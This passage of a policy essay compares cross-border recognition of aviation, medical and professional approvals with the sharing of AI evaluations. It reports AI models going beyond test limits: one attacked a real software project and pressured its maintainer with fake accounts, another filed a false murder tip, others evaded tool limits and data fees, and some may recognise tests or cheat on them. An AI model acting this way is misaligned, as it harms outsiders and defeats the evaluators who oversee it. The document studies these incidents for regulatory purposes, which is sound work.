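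The FAA had not understood MCAS either. After the crashes it set up an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The panel found that the FAA had inadequate awareness of how MCAS worked and limited involvement in overseeing it, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The certification documents submitted to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function, Shepardson and Freed (2019) reported in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*. In the letter introducing JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel's chair asked whether poor communication had let MCAS grow from a fairly benign system into a much more aggressive one without anyone considering the consequences. The FAA's understanding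 of the plane depended heavily on Boeing's account, and EASA's depended on what reached it through the same channel, so on MCAS the two regulators' reviews were barely independent.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. On November 7 the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that told pilots how to respond if the nose dropped by itself. EASA endorsed the order the same day, so it relied on the FAA for the remedy as well as the original approval. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157. China grounded its fleet on March 11, EASA suspended flights in Europe on March 12, and the FAA, which had certified the plane, grounded it on March 13.

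EASA then did the work it had previously left to others. About 20 of its experts worked on the plane for around 20 months, according to EASA (2020). They reviewed the whole flight control system and ran their own flight and simulator tests. They found that wires to the tail ran too close together, so that one fault could move the stabilizer without a command, and they judged the pilots' workload excessive under one emergency procedure. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize certain autopilot faults within half a second, but EASA allowed them a full second. EASA also prohibited a type of precision approach that its simulator tests did not fully support. Europe cleared the plane on January 27, 2021, after the United States, Canada and Brazil.

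The wiring fault suggests that it may not be enough for importing authorities to simply check more. EASA had listed the application of the wiring rules among its topics in the original validation, but the faulty installation still got through. EASA's second review was better partly because the crashes had shown it where to look, and partly because it had far more time and its own test results.

EASA's executive director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the 2011 agreement had progressively reduced European involvement in FAA-approved projects, and that EASA would now take a more independent role, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). AviTrader's *FAA and EASA update aviation safety agreement* (2017) reported a September 2017 revision that allowed more approvals without technical involvement. The revision came too late to affect the original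 MAX approval, but it shows that the two authorities were moving toward less review of each other's approvals before the crashes. In June 2026 EASA was still completing its own validation of the two newest variants, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, according to Aviación al Día's *Boeing 737 MAX 7 and MAX 10 certification enters final stretch* (2026). EASA also keeps a list of safety topics that automatically trigger its technical review of an American aircraft, and has added system safety to it.

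FAA and EASA still rely on each other's approvals, and the procedures they adopted in 2023 keep the "same validity" principle. Each authority must now check every year a sample of the approvals it accepted without review. But the procedures also call for measures of how far the second authority has reduced its involvement, including working hours, flight-test hours and time to approval. None of these measures counts faults that the first authority missed. Officials who have to report falling hours have a reason to look less closely, and it would take another serious failure to show that they had gone too far.

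### One fault and ten jurisdictions

A simple calculation separates the effects of relying on other jurisdictions from the effects of relying on the wrong ones. Suppose ten jurisdictions each review a product themselves, and each has a 0.1 probability of missing a certain fault. On average, one will admit the faulty product. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten admit it is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

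Now suppose one of them reviews the product and the other nine accept the result. There is a one in ten chance that the reviewer misses the fault and all ten admit the product; otherwise, none do. The expected number of admissions is still 0.1 × 10 = 1, but the failures now happen together.

Finally, suppose one of the ten is laxer than the rest and misses the fault with probability 0.3. Under separate reviews, the expected number of jurisdictions that admit the faulty product rises only from 1 to 1.2. Under recognition, applicants can choose the lax assessor, and the expected number becomes 0.3 × 10 = 3.

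| Arrangement | Chance that at least one jurisdiction admits the product | Chance that all ten do | Expected number that admit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate reviews | 65% | One in ten billion | 1 |
| One shared review, miss rate 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| One shared review by the laxest assessor, miss rate 0.3 | 30% | 30% | 3 |
| Two independent reviews, either of which can block the product | 1% | 1% | 0.1 |

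One failure in all ten places can be worse than ten failures in one place each, depending on the product. If a faulty kettle burns people at the same rate everywhere, the total harm is the same either way, and recognition costs a tenth as much. The shared failure is worse when harm grows faster than the number of places affected, as when hospitals everywhere lose the same device at once. Separate reviews also produce warnings. With a miss rate of 0.1, about nine of the ten jurisdictions would refuse the faulty product, and the one that admitted it would have good reason to look again.

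The last row of the table shows that two reviews cost a fifth as much as ten and, if the second reviewer is independent, let through a tenth as many faults. If the second reviewer works from the same documents and misses half of what the first one missed, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the expected number is 0.5. If the manufacturer's documents leave out the fault, as nearly happened with MCAS, a second reader adds almost nothing, and even ten might all miss it. A second reviewer should therefore run its own tests, even if that means checking fewer things.

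The medicine and aviation schemes also limit the applicant's choice of assessor. European authorities and the FDA have to accept each other's inspections only when the factory is on the inspecting authority's own territory, so a company cannot pick a lenient inspector without moving its plant. Boeing could not have asked another country to certify the 737 MAX first while designing it in the United States. A firewall maker can generally choose among the countries that issue Common Criteria certificates, which makes the ceiling on those certificates more important. Members of an AI arrangement could remove that choice by assigning each product to a reviewer.

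When applicants can choose their assessor, the weakest member's quality matters more than the average. In the example, improving a good assessor's miss rate from 0.1 to 0.05 would change nothing, because applicants would still go to the lax one. Lowering the lax assessor's miss rate to 0.1 would cut the expected number of misses from 3 to 1. This strongly supports the FDA's slow method of examining every European authority separately, and limiting an authority to the inspections it does well, as the FDA did with Malta and Slovakia.

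## Relying on AI evaluations carried out elsewhere

A shared review saves work only if the receiving regulator can draw the same conclusions from its result as the regulator who produced it. An AI evaluation usually produces a score, such as the share of tasks that a model handled safely. The score depends on the tasks, the settings, the tools and whoever marked the answers, as well as on the model. A regulator who accepts a score without checking it assumes that another competent tester would have reached about the same figure, and that the model will behave in use as it did in the test.

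### What the joint tests measured

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government institutes that test AI. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government research body, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name around the time of a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, and Britain became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

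Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have published three joint testing exercises. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a proof-of-concept trial on a single model, according to the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which examined whether results change with the language of the test, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The third, in 2025, covered agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser.

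Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the third exercise in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. Half of it dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes translated 156 English tasks into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, and gave them to two unnamed models. In some tasks the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to open contained a planted instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. People marked each attempt as a pass or a fail, and two other models also judged the same attempts.

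The larger model passed between 33 and 57 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46 percent. The smaller one averaged 23 percent. The larger model did better in English than in most other languages, but the smaller one did not, so a regulator could not predict the Kiswahili result by applying a fixed correction to the English one.

Singapore's institute ran all the main tests on its own software and sent the records to the other institutes for marking. The exercise therefore shows little about whether laboratories in Nairobi and Paris would get the same score if each ran the tests itself. It does show that scores can depend on who marks the records. Markers disagreed on whether an agent does harm by unblocking a website or by sending a doctor a patient's details with the name included. Some always chose pass or fail, while others readily marked hard cases as not applicable.

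The two judge models were less reliable than the human markers. Depending on the language, one model's marks differed from the human marker's on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, and the other's on 23 to 41 percent. The models were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter than the human markers. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task, an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judge models classified the request as harmless. Many evaluators use judge models because people cannot read thousands of records. A regulator working in Kiswahili therefore has more reason than one working in French to check whether people or models did the marking.

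The sample was also small. If the 156 tasks were a random sample of the tasks an agent might face, a measured pass rate of 46 percent would be compatible with a true rate of about 38 to 54 percent, so a regulator with a pass mark of 50 percent could not tell whether the model had met it.

### One model under different settings

The other half of the exercise came closer to a comparison of laboratories. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, tested two openly available models on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They used 40 professional-level tasks from one collection and 79 easier ones from another. They agreed on a common starting setup, then varied one setting at a time.

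The choice of task collection affected the success rate more than anything else. Giving the model extra instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. High temperature, a setting that makes each choice of the next word more random, lowered the success rate of only one of the two models. Seah and colleagues suspect that the second model's success rate held up because other settings stopped it from choosing very unlikely words. A test report that gave the temperature but not those settings would not let anyone repeat the result.

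Much of the variation came from chance. On the easier collection, one model had mixed results on 57 percent of the tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, and the other model had mixed results on 49 percent. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving a task on each try. A laboratory that tries once will probably report that the model cannot do it. A laboratory that tries ten times and counts any success has a 97 percent chance of reporting that it can, since 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97. Both reports are accurate. The ten-try result is more useful to a regulator worried about attackers, who can try again, while the average success rate is more useful to a hospital, which acts on each answer as it comes.

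A setting that makes little difference in one test can matter in a later one. In the 2025 exercise, doubling the amount of text a model could process on each attempt barely raised its success rate. By mid-2026, UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reported that higher limits changed the measured ability of AI agents and even the apparent speed of progress. The most likely explanation is that newer models make better use of long attempts. If a recognition agreement had specified the 2025 limit, its members would now all be using the same method and underestimating what models can do. UK AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations, so a score can overstate a model's skill unless somebody reads the records behind it.

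In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on good practice, which covers how to keep evaluations comparable, including their model settings and scoring rules. The guidance is for outside evaluators and does not oblige any member to accept another's results. Unlike the issuers of Common Criteria certificates, the institutes do not examine one another's competence. When two institutes want a common result, they tend to test together, as the British and American institutes did with the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

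### The British incident of July 2026

Even with good grading and identical settings, anyone relying on an evaluation done elsewhere would still be assuming that a model behaves in use as it does in a test. UK AISI accidentally obtained unusually direct evidence on this. It was measuring how well models could carry out cyberattacks, and had given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do at their most capable. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

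One of the models was Claude Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic. UK AISI had asked it to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. In the most serious run, the model tried to reach the flag through a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute says that no real-world harm resulted.

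In October the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 went on attacking in every sample. When the researchers stopped and asked it directly, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Even after they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. An evaluator who had only questioned the model would have recorded the right answers but learned little about what it would do.

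The researchers then wrote 100 other simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and read its reasoning for not doing so in the remaining runs.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
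| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable version with the same inclinations might go ahead. A second regulator who received only the percentages could not know this.

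Anthropic's newer models look much better than Mythos 5 in alignment tests, which check whether a model respects the limits it has been given. But the newer models also noted far more often that they might be in such a test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement is better conduct and how much is a better ability to recognize the test. A test may also make a model look worse than it is. In 89 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated, and a model that believes nothing is real may act worse than it would in a real situation. The researchers still advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence, partly because Mythos 5 had attacked a real person while describing that person as simulated.

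Volkswagen's diesel cars passed European emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced emissions until it ended. Approval in one EU country counted in all the others, so the deception affected them too. Researchers in the United States caught it by measuring exhaust on the open road, and American regulators made the case public in 2015. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. In either case, a second regulator gains little by repeating the same test. To check an AI model, it needs a test of a different design or records of how the model behaves with real users.

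The incident also shows that a test can itself do harm abroad. An FDA inspector visiting a factory in Ireland puts nobody in Brazil at risk, but an AI agent tested in London with internet access can reach a programmer in any country. That programmer's government had no say in the test and no means of knowing about it. A recognition agreement for AI evaluators therefore needs to require that they be able to contain their tests, a requirement with no close parallel in the medicines annex.

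UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. By October 1 it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests, and it could resume most of its work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These changes are sensible, but a sealed environment is harder to make realistic. Agents in the 2025 joint exercise sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation, often because the imitation tools were crude. Evaluators may have to choose between a safe test that the model recognizes as a test and a realistic one that can reach outsiders.

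### What a second regulator has to know

If a regulator in Kenya receives a British evaluation of an AI agent that answers bank customers and moves money between their accounts, it should first check exactly which version was tested. In the British scenarios, the result was 60 percent for Mythos 5 and 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1, and a bank's customers would be unlikely to notice the change of name. The regulator also needs to know the settings, the number of attempts, the limit on each attempt, and the rule for combining attempts into one score.

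The list of tools matters because an agent that can only read balances poses a different risk from one that can make payments. The safeguards matter too. The British tests were run with Anthropic's cyber safeguards switched off, which is the right way to find out what a model could do if they failed. But the result does not describe the product the bank has bought, and a test with the safeguards on would not show what the model could do without them. The Kenyan regulator therefore needs to know whether the safeguards were on during the evaluation.

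A jurisdiction relying on an outside evaluation should also ask what access the evaluators had. Järviniemi and colleagues could read the full reasoning that each model wrote before acting, and they say this was crucial to understanding the incident. Someone testing the public version of a product may see only the final answers and not know that the model suspected a test. Evaluators with more access can support stronger conclusions, so a report that omits the level of access is hard to use.

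Language and local conditions are the hardest things to assess from a distance. In the joint exercise, one model's output was almost always in the language of the task, while the other's was only about half the time in Telugu. Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks for that exercise, including some on phishing and impersonation. Running a local set like that on the agent the bank will use would add little to the cost of a thorough foreign evaluation. It would serve the same purpose as the short course on state law that Tennessee requires of visiting physical therapists.

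Evaluators cannot publish everything. In a post for the network, Canada's institute argued for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards. It also warned that publishing test questions can spoil them, since they may end up in the next model's training data. Regulators can share some of this material in confidence, as the FDA did with trade secrets. After the July incident, UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete records and a larger group could read redacted ones. UK AISI is also giving METR, an independent evaluation organization, access for its own review.

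### Foreign assessors under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act already includes a form of recognition. Before some high-risk products go on sale, a notified body, an independent organization designated by an EU country, must check that they meet the requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 39*, a body established outside the EU may do this work if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the same requirements as a European one or ensures "an equivalent level of compliance." Under the European Commission's *Recital 127*, part of the law's preamble, the Commission should also look for suitable international instruments and, in particular, pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries.

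This is the ordinary kind of mutual recognition agreement, like the one for Japanese routers, so a laboratory in Singapore would have to use the EU's requirements to examine a system for the European market. The word "may" also leaves the EU free to refuse a qualified body.

No agreement of this kind for AI appears to exist yet. Article 39 has applied since August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39*, but an agreement would have little to cover so far because the duties for high-risk systems have been postponed. They were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amending law that took effect in late July moved the date to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, hiring, education and migration, and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already covers, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*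 explains. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up assessment arrangements in the member countries. Until Europe's own assessors have standards to work from, it is hard to say what would make a foreign assessor equivalent.

Article 39 would also apply to fewer systems than its wording suggests. The AI Act lets developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess the systems themselves, so hiring software would usually have no outside certificate to recognize. Notified bodies mainly assess biometric systems and products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside check. General-purpose models such as Mythos 5 fall under a separate part of the law, which the Commission enforces itself.

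### Certificates for companies and reports on systems

Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 for managing AI, are already easily recognized in other countries. The standard requires an organization that builds or uses AI to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct problems. A certification body checks that it does so and issues a certificate, normally for three years with yearly follow-up visits. If an accreditation body has vouched for the certifier, the certificate carries weight abroad through the same chain of peer evaluation that supports Mexican cable tests.

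The auditors examine the organization's procedures, not how any model behaves, and the certificate may cover only part of a company. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified, about 18 months before Mythos 5 attacked the software project. The attack does not contradict the certificate, which would still be useful evidence for a regulator who wanted to recognize developers. The certificate might also help show who is responsible for fixing a fault, but it would be a poor reason to skip an evaluation.

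Singapore's work focuses more on AI products. In 2022 its government introduced AI Verify, a voluntary framework that combines questions about a company's procedures with technical tests of its system. The same effort produced Moonshot, the testing software that Singapore's institute used in the 2025 joint exercise. Singapore also began a pilot program that year that paired companies deploying generative AI with specialist testing firms, which examined whole applications in the setting where people would use them.

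A company that completes AI Verify gets a report but no license or safety certificate, because the framework sets no pass mark. A foreign regulator cannot admit the product based on the report alone, but it can read what the testers did and apply its own threshold. Singapore's institute has since published advice on testing complete systems, recommending realistic test environments and a mix of automatic rules, judge models and human markers. A hospital or a bank would learn more from reports made that way than from a management certificate.

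## Sharing complaints and withdrawing permission across borders

Even a careful evaluation misses some faults, so jurisdictions that accept one another's approvals also need to hear about problems found elsewhere and be able to withdraw permission. Licensure compacts have done this for people since 2000, but they differ in how far one state's decision to suspend someone binds the others.

### One complaint under two compacts

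Suppose Dana, the Ohio nurse from the earlier examples, sees a Tennessee patient by video. Paul, a physician at the same clinic, also lives in Ohio. He holds Ohio, Colorado and Tennessee licenses through the physician compact, with Ohio as his state of principal license. Each has a patient who complains to Tennessee that the clinician was drunk during the call and recommended a dangerous dose of insulin.

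NCSBN's text of the nursing compact lets Tennessee bar Dana, a nurse licensed in Ohio, from treating people in Tennessee, but gives only Ohio "the power to take adverse action" against her license. Ohio's board must give Tennessee's report "the same priority and effect" as a complaint about something Dana did in Ohio, and it applies Ohio law. It can accept Tennessee's factual findings instead of investigating again, as long as it follows its own procedures. The compact sets no deadline for Ohio to act. If Ohio suspends the license, Dana also loses her right to work in the other member states until every "encumbrance," meaning any limit on full practice, is removed from it.

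The physician compact, whose text appears in the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act authorizing Massachusetts entry into the interstate medical licensure compact* (2025), has two rules that automatically extend discipline to other member states. If a physician's principal state suspends or revokes their license, their licenses in other member states are given the same status "without further action necessary by any member board." If another member state suspends or revokes a license, the physician's remaining licenses are suspended "automatically and immediately" for 90 days to give the other boards time to investigate. Fines, reprimands and probation do not trigger either rule.

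The deadlines below come from the Interstate Commission of Nurse Licensure Compact Administrators' *Final Rules* (2024) and the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact Commission's *Rule on Coordinated Information System, Joint Investigations and Disciplinary Actions* (2023).

| 2026 | Event | Dana, nurse | Paul, physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | The patients complain to Tennessee | Works in all three states | Works in all three states |
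| March 16 | Tennessee finds the complaints credible and serious, and investigates in confidence | Tennessee must note the investigation in the shared database by March 31, where other boards can see it but the public cannot | Tennessee may tell the joint commission, but has to share its file only if another board asks |
| April 6 | Tennessee suspends both | Can no longer work in Tennessee | Loses all three licenses, two of them for 90 days |
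| April 13 | | | Tennessee's deadline for telling the commission, which notifies Ohio and Colorado at once |
| April 21 | | Tennessee's deadline for reporting its order to the database | |
| June 15 | Ohio suspends both | Can no longer work in any member state | His Colorado suspension now lasts until Colorado lifts it |
| July 5 | | | The 90 days would have ended, had Ohio not acted |

Dana could keep treating Colorado patients for 70 days after Tennessee judged her too dangerous to treat patients there. Colorado could have barred her sooner, but it might not have known about Tennessee's decision, because the compact requires the database's administrator to notify only the home state. Boards must check the database when a nurse applies for a multistate license, but not when she renews it.

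Paul's patients were better protected after April 6 than before it. Physician boards must report public complaints and public discipline within ten business days, but they don't have to share confidential investigations. Paul's Ohio license was suspended automatically on April 6, but Ohio's board might not have heard until a week later.

If Tennessee's board was wrong about Paul, its mistake put him out of work in three states. The drafters allowed for such mistakes by letting each board end its own automatic suspension early, and a 2022 rule lets boards do so immediately. This protects innocent physicians, but a board that is lenient with local doctors could use the same power to lift a suspension on the day it begins.

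Newer compacts work differently. Under the dental compact, reproduced in the Arizona Senate's *dentists; dental hygienists; compact* (2026), a restriction that one remote state places on a dentist's privilege applies in every other remote state, but only the state that issued her license can act against it. If Dana were a dentist, Tennessee's order would stop her in Colorado but not in Ohio, where she probably has most of her patients. Discipline carries over least under the school psychologist compact in the Alabama Legislature's *SB61* (2025). Members must report discipline to a joint commission and share their files "upon request," but a remote state's order has no effect in any other state.

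Under the nursing compact, when a nurse enters a confidential monitoring program, which some boards use instead of discipline, her home state must still report this to the database and withdraw her right to practice elsewhere until she finishes. Without that rule, a board's leniency toward one nurse could put patients in 42 other jurisdictions at risk.

### Alerts that nobody has to act on

Each compact's database covers one profession and only the member states. The closest thing to a national record is the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that opened in 1990. Hospitals, licensing boards and malpractice insurers must report certain disciplinary actions and payments to it. Hospitals must check it when a doctor applies to work there and then every two years. Licensing boards may check it, but federal law does not require it, and patients cannot look up a doctor by name.

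The data bank's usefulness depends on the reports it receives. In 1995 the inspector general of the US health department found that about three-quarters of hospitals had reported no actions in the data bank's first three years or so. Some had nothing to report, but that can hardly explain so many. Hospitals must report a restriction on a doctor's work only if it lasts more than 30 days, so they can easily avoid reporting by imposing shorter ones.

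Patients can be harmed when information about a doctor's misconduct stays local. In the early 2000s, a Louisiana anesthesia practice dismissed an anesthesiologist for coming to work impaired. Two former colleagues then wrote him glowing references, and the hospital where they all worked confirmed only his dates of employment. A hospital in Washington State hired him, and a patient in his care suffered severe brain damage. In *Kadlec Medical Center v. Lakeview Anesthesia Associates* (2008), a federal appeals court ruled that the colleagues could be liable for misleading the new employer, but that the Louisiana hospital had no duty to volunteer what it knew. A reporting system therefore has to require this kind of disclosure, because general law may not.

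Since 2016, an EU authority that bans or restricts a health professional, or someone who teaches children, has had to alert every other member country within three days through the Internal Market Information System (IMI), a network that links public authorities. Many of the alerts concern minor matters. The European Commission's *PQ Alerts sent in IMI 2016-2019* (2019) breaks down one set of 16,558 alerts, of which 8,212 were about nurses and 2,700 about doctors. Roughly half of the total had "other reasons," such as administrative ones, and officials have to search through these to find the alerts about dangerous professionals.

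In October 2025, the Norwegian newspaper VG, the Times of London and the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP) led a group of journalists that published *Bad Practice*, an investigation of doctors who were banned in one country but licensed in another. The 48 media partners, in 46 countries, gathered more than 2.5 million records, according to the Investigative Journalism Bureau, a Canadian partner. They confirmed more than 100 such cases, and most of the doctors were still working, VSquare reported. Reporters checked this by phoning clinics, booking appointments online and visiting in person. The count is a minimum, not a failure rate, because nobody knows how many cases they missed.

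The causes varied. The Irish Times (2025) found that Malta, Estonia and Greece rarely use the system and that Switzerland has no access to it. Britain stopped using it after Brexit and now shares data country by country. Its medical regulator told the paper that doctors are responsible for disclosing sanctions against them, though sanctioned doctors have a strong reason not to. The Irish Times also found that 11 doctors whom British authorities had sanctioned were on Ireland's register with no public notice of their misconduct. Another 16 whom Ireland had sanctioned could still work abroad. The Irish Medical Council said it had followed proper procedures in every case, which would mean the procedures themselves are inadequate.

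Some dangerous doctors never trigger a European alert. OCCRP's *System Failure* reports that Finland can revoke a doctor's license only for work-related crimes, so a doctor convicted of rape may have no ban to report. Others move before an alert exists, because the alert covers decisions, not open complaints. One ophthalmologist got an Irish license in January 2021, shortly after colleagues at a Norwegian hospital had made formal complaints about him. Norway struck him off later that year, but he kept his Irish license until 2023, according to The Irish Times' *New investigation shows doctors sanctioned abroad able to practise in Ireland*. Under the nursing compact, a board would have had to report a serious investigation while it was still open.

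Even an alert that arrives on time may have no effect. Romania's medical college told OCCRP that it had no obligation to act on alerts. OCCRP's newsletter noted that alerts contain little information and that nobody has to read them, and a later article was headlined *European Authorities Aren't Opening Alerts About Banned Doctors, Data Shows*. Norway's health minister has since suggested a joint European register of doctors, according to OCCRP's *Health Officials Call For Action Over Banned Doctors Still Practicing in Europe*, and the European Commission has agreed to review proposals for a stronger alert system.

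A register would make it easier to look people up, but officials would still have to do it. The physician compact avoids this problem by making suspension the default. If Colorado's officials ignore the notice about Paul, his license stays suspended for 90 days, whereas a doctor named in an EU alert keeps working if the authority ignores it. Any arrangement that relies on busy officials should produce the safer outcome when they do nothing.

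American compacts may be no better at checking that members report on time. The nursing commission's rules let its executive committee write to a state it suspects of breaking them, and the state has 30 days to answer. But the *Nurse Licensure Compact Commission Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* describes a toolkit that boards use to assess their own compliance, which is a much weaker check than the audits that FDA inspectors observe in Europe.

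### A false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases. The model filled in the site's tip form and indicated that it might know something about a real murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective.

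Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, according to Landymore (2026) in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. It told the police on October 7, CBS News reported. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable." Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and nine more to tell anyone in Philadelphia. Those nine days would have met the nursing compact's 15-day standard for reporting. A stricter deadline for reporting known faults would have made little difference here, because most of the delay came before anyone knew about the fault.

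The police had the tip in their records all along but did not know that a machine had written it. Dana's patient knows who treated her and can complain to a board, but someone who receives a form, an email or a piece of code from an AI agent may not know that an agent sent it or which company to call. Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring agents to identify themselves and their developer whenever they submit something to an outsider, but regulators will still receive fewer complaints than a nursing board does.

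Developers can search their own records on a scale that no licensing board could manage. In July, after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. The scan had missed some transcripts, and in August, while collecting records to share with the evaluator METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in that dated from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as serious.

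The January case came to light because an outside reviewer was about to see the records, which is a good reason to give outsiders regular access. Anthropic had those records because it ran the tests itself. When a bank runs an agent on its own computers, the developer may have no transcripts to search, and the bank may not know what to look for. An agreement should therefore require whoever holds the records to review them at fixed intervals. If Anthropic had searched its test records every month and reported within three days, as European authorities must after banning a doctor, the police would have heard within about 34 days, provided the search caught the tip.

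The Philadelphia tip was one of several unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed on October 9. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a token or fee that protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on the model's web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It notified each US agency involved and briefed the White House, but withheld the organizations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

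Withholding the names was reasonable, but it left other jurisdictions to learn of the problem from the news. A police force in Canada with a similar website had as much reason to know as Philadelphia did. Some US states require developers to report serious incidents, but a report to one state does not automatically reach another. Members of an AI arrangement could require the developer or deployer to report each fault to a shared register, which would notify every member at once. Investigators could keep sensitive details among themselves, as nursing boards do with open investigations.

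Each entry should be more detailed than a European alert. It should give the exact model version, the tools and instructions in use, the steps that reproduce the fault, the known deployers, and whether the developer has a fix. The developer should also have to file an entry when it repairs a fault quietly, without a regulator's order. Like a nurse's confidential monitoring program, a quiet repair may be the right remedy, but the other jurisdictions are still relying on the old approval.

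### Who can switch an AI system off

Tennessee can stop Dana from practicing there with a letter, because seeing another patient would then be illegal. An order against an AI system works only if it reaches whoever runs the computers. When the developer hosts the model, it can disable a version for all its customers or for those in one country. When a hospital runs its own copy, only the hospital can turn it off. If the developer has published the weights, anyone may have a copy, and regulators can stop only the deployers they know about. Regulators should consider this before recognizing an open-weight model, since they could never fully withdraw the recognition.

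Whoever receives the order also needs a fallback. A hospital could return to an earlier version or have staff do the work by hand, but only if it has kept the earlier version and enough trained staff. Regulators could make a fallback a condition of approval and require a practice shutdown once a year, much as hospitals test their backup generators.

Other members then have to decide whether to follow one member's suspension. Let *p* be the probability that the reported fault is real, *h* the harm that a faulty system does in a day, and *c* the loss from a day without the system. Each day of suspension prevents expected harm of *p × h* and causes a loss of *c*, so suspending is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *c/h*. If *h* is five times *c*, suspending is worthwhile when the chance that the fault is real is above 20 percent.

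How much evidence members should need before suspending a system depends on its use. If a radiologist reads every brain scan anyway, a hospital loses little by switching off the program that flags possible strokes, so an unproven report should be enough to suspend it everywhere. If the system dispatches ambulances, a shutdown could kill people, so members might keep it running, with a person confirming each decision, until they have better evidence. Members can settle which rule applies when they first approve the system for a stated use, rather than during an emergency.

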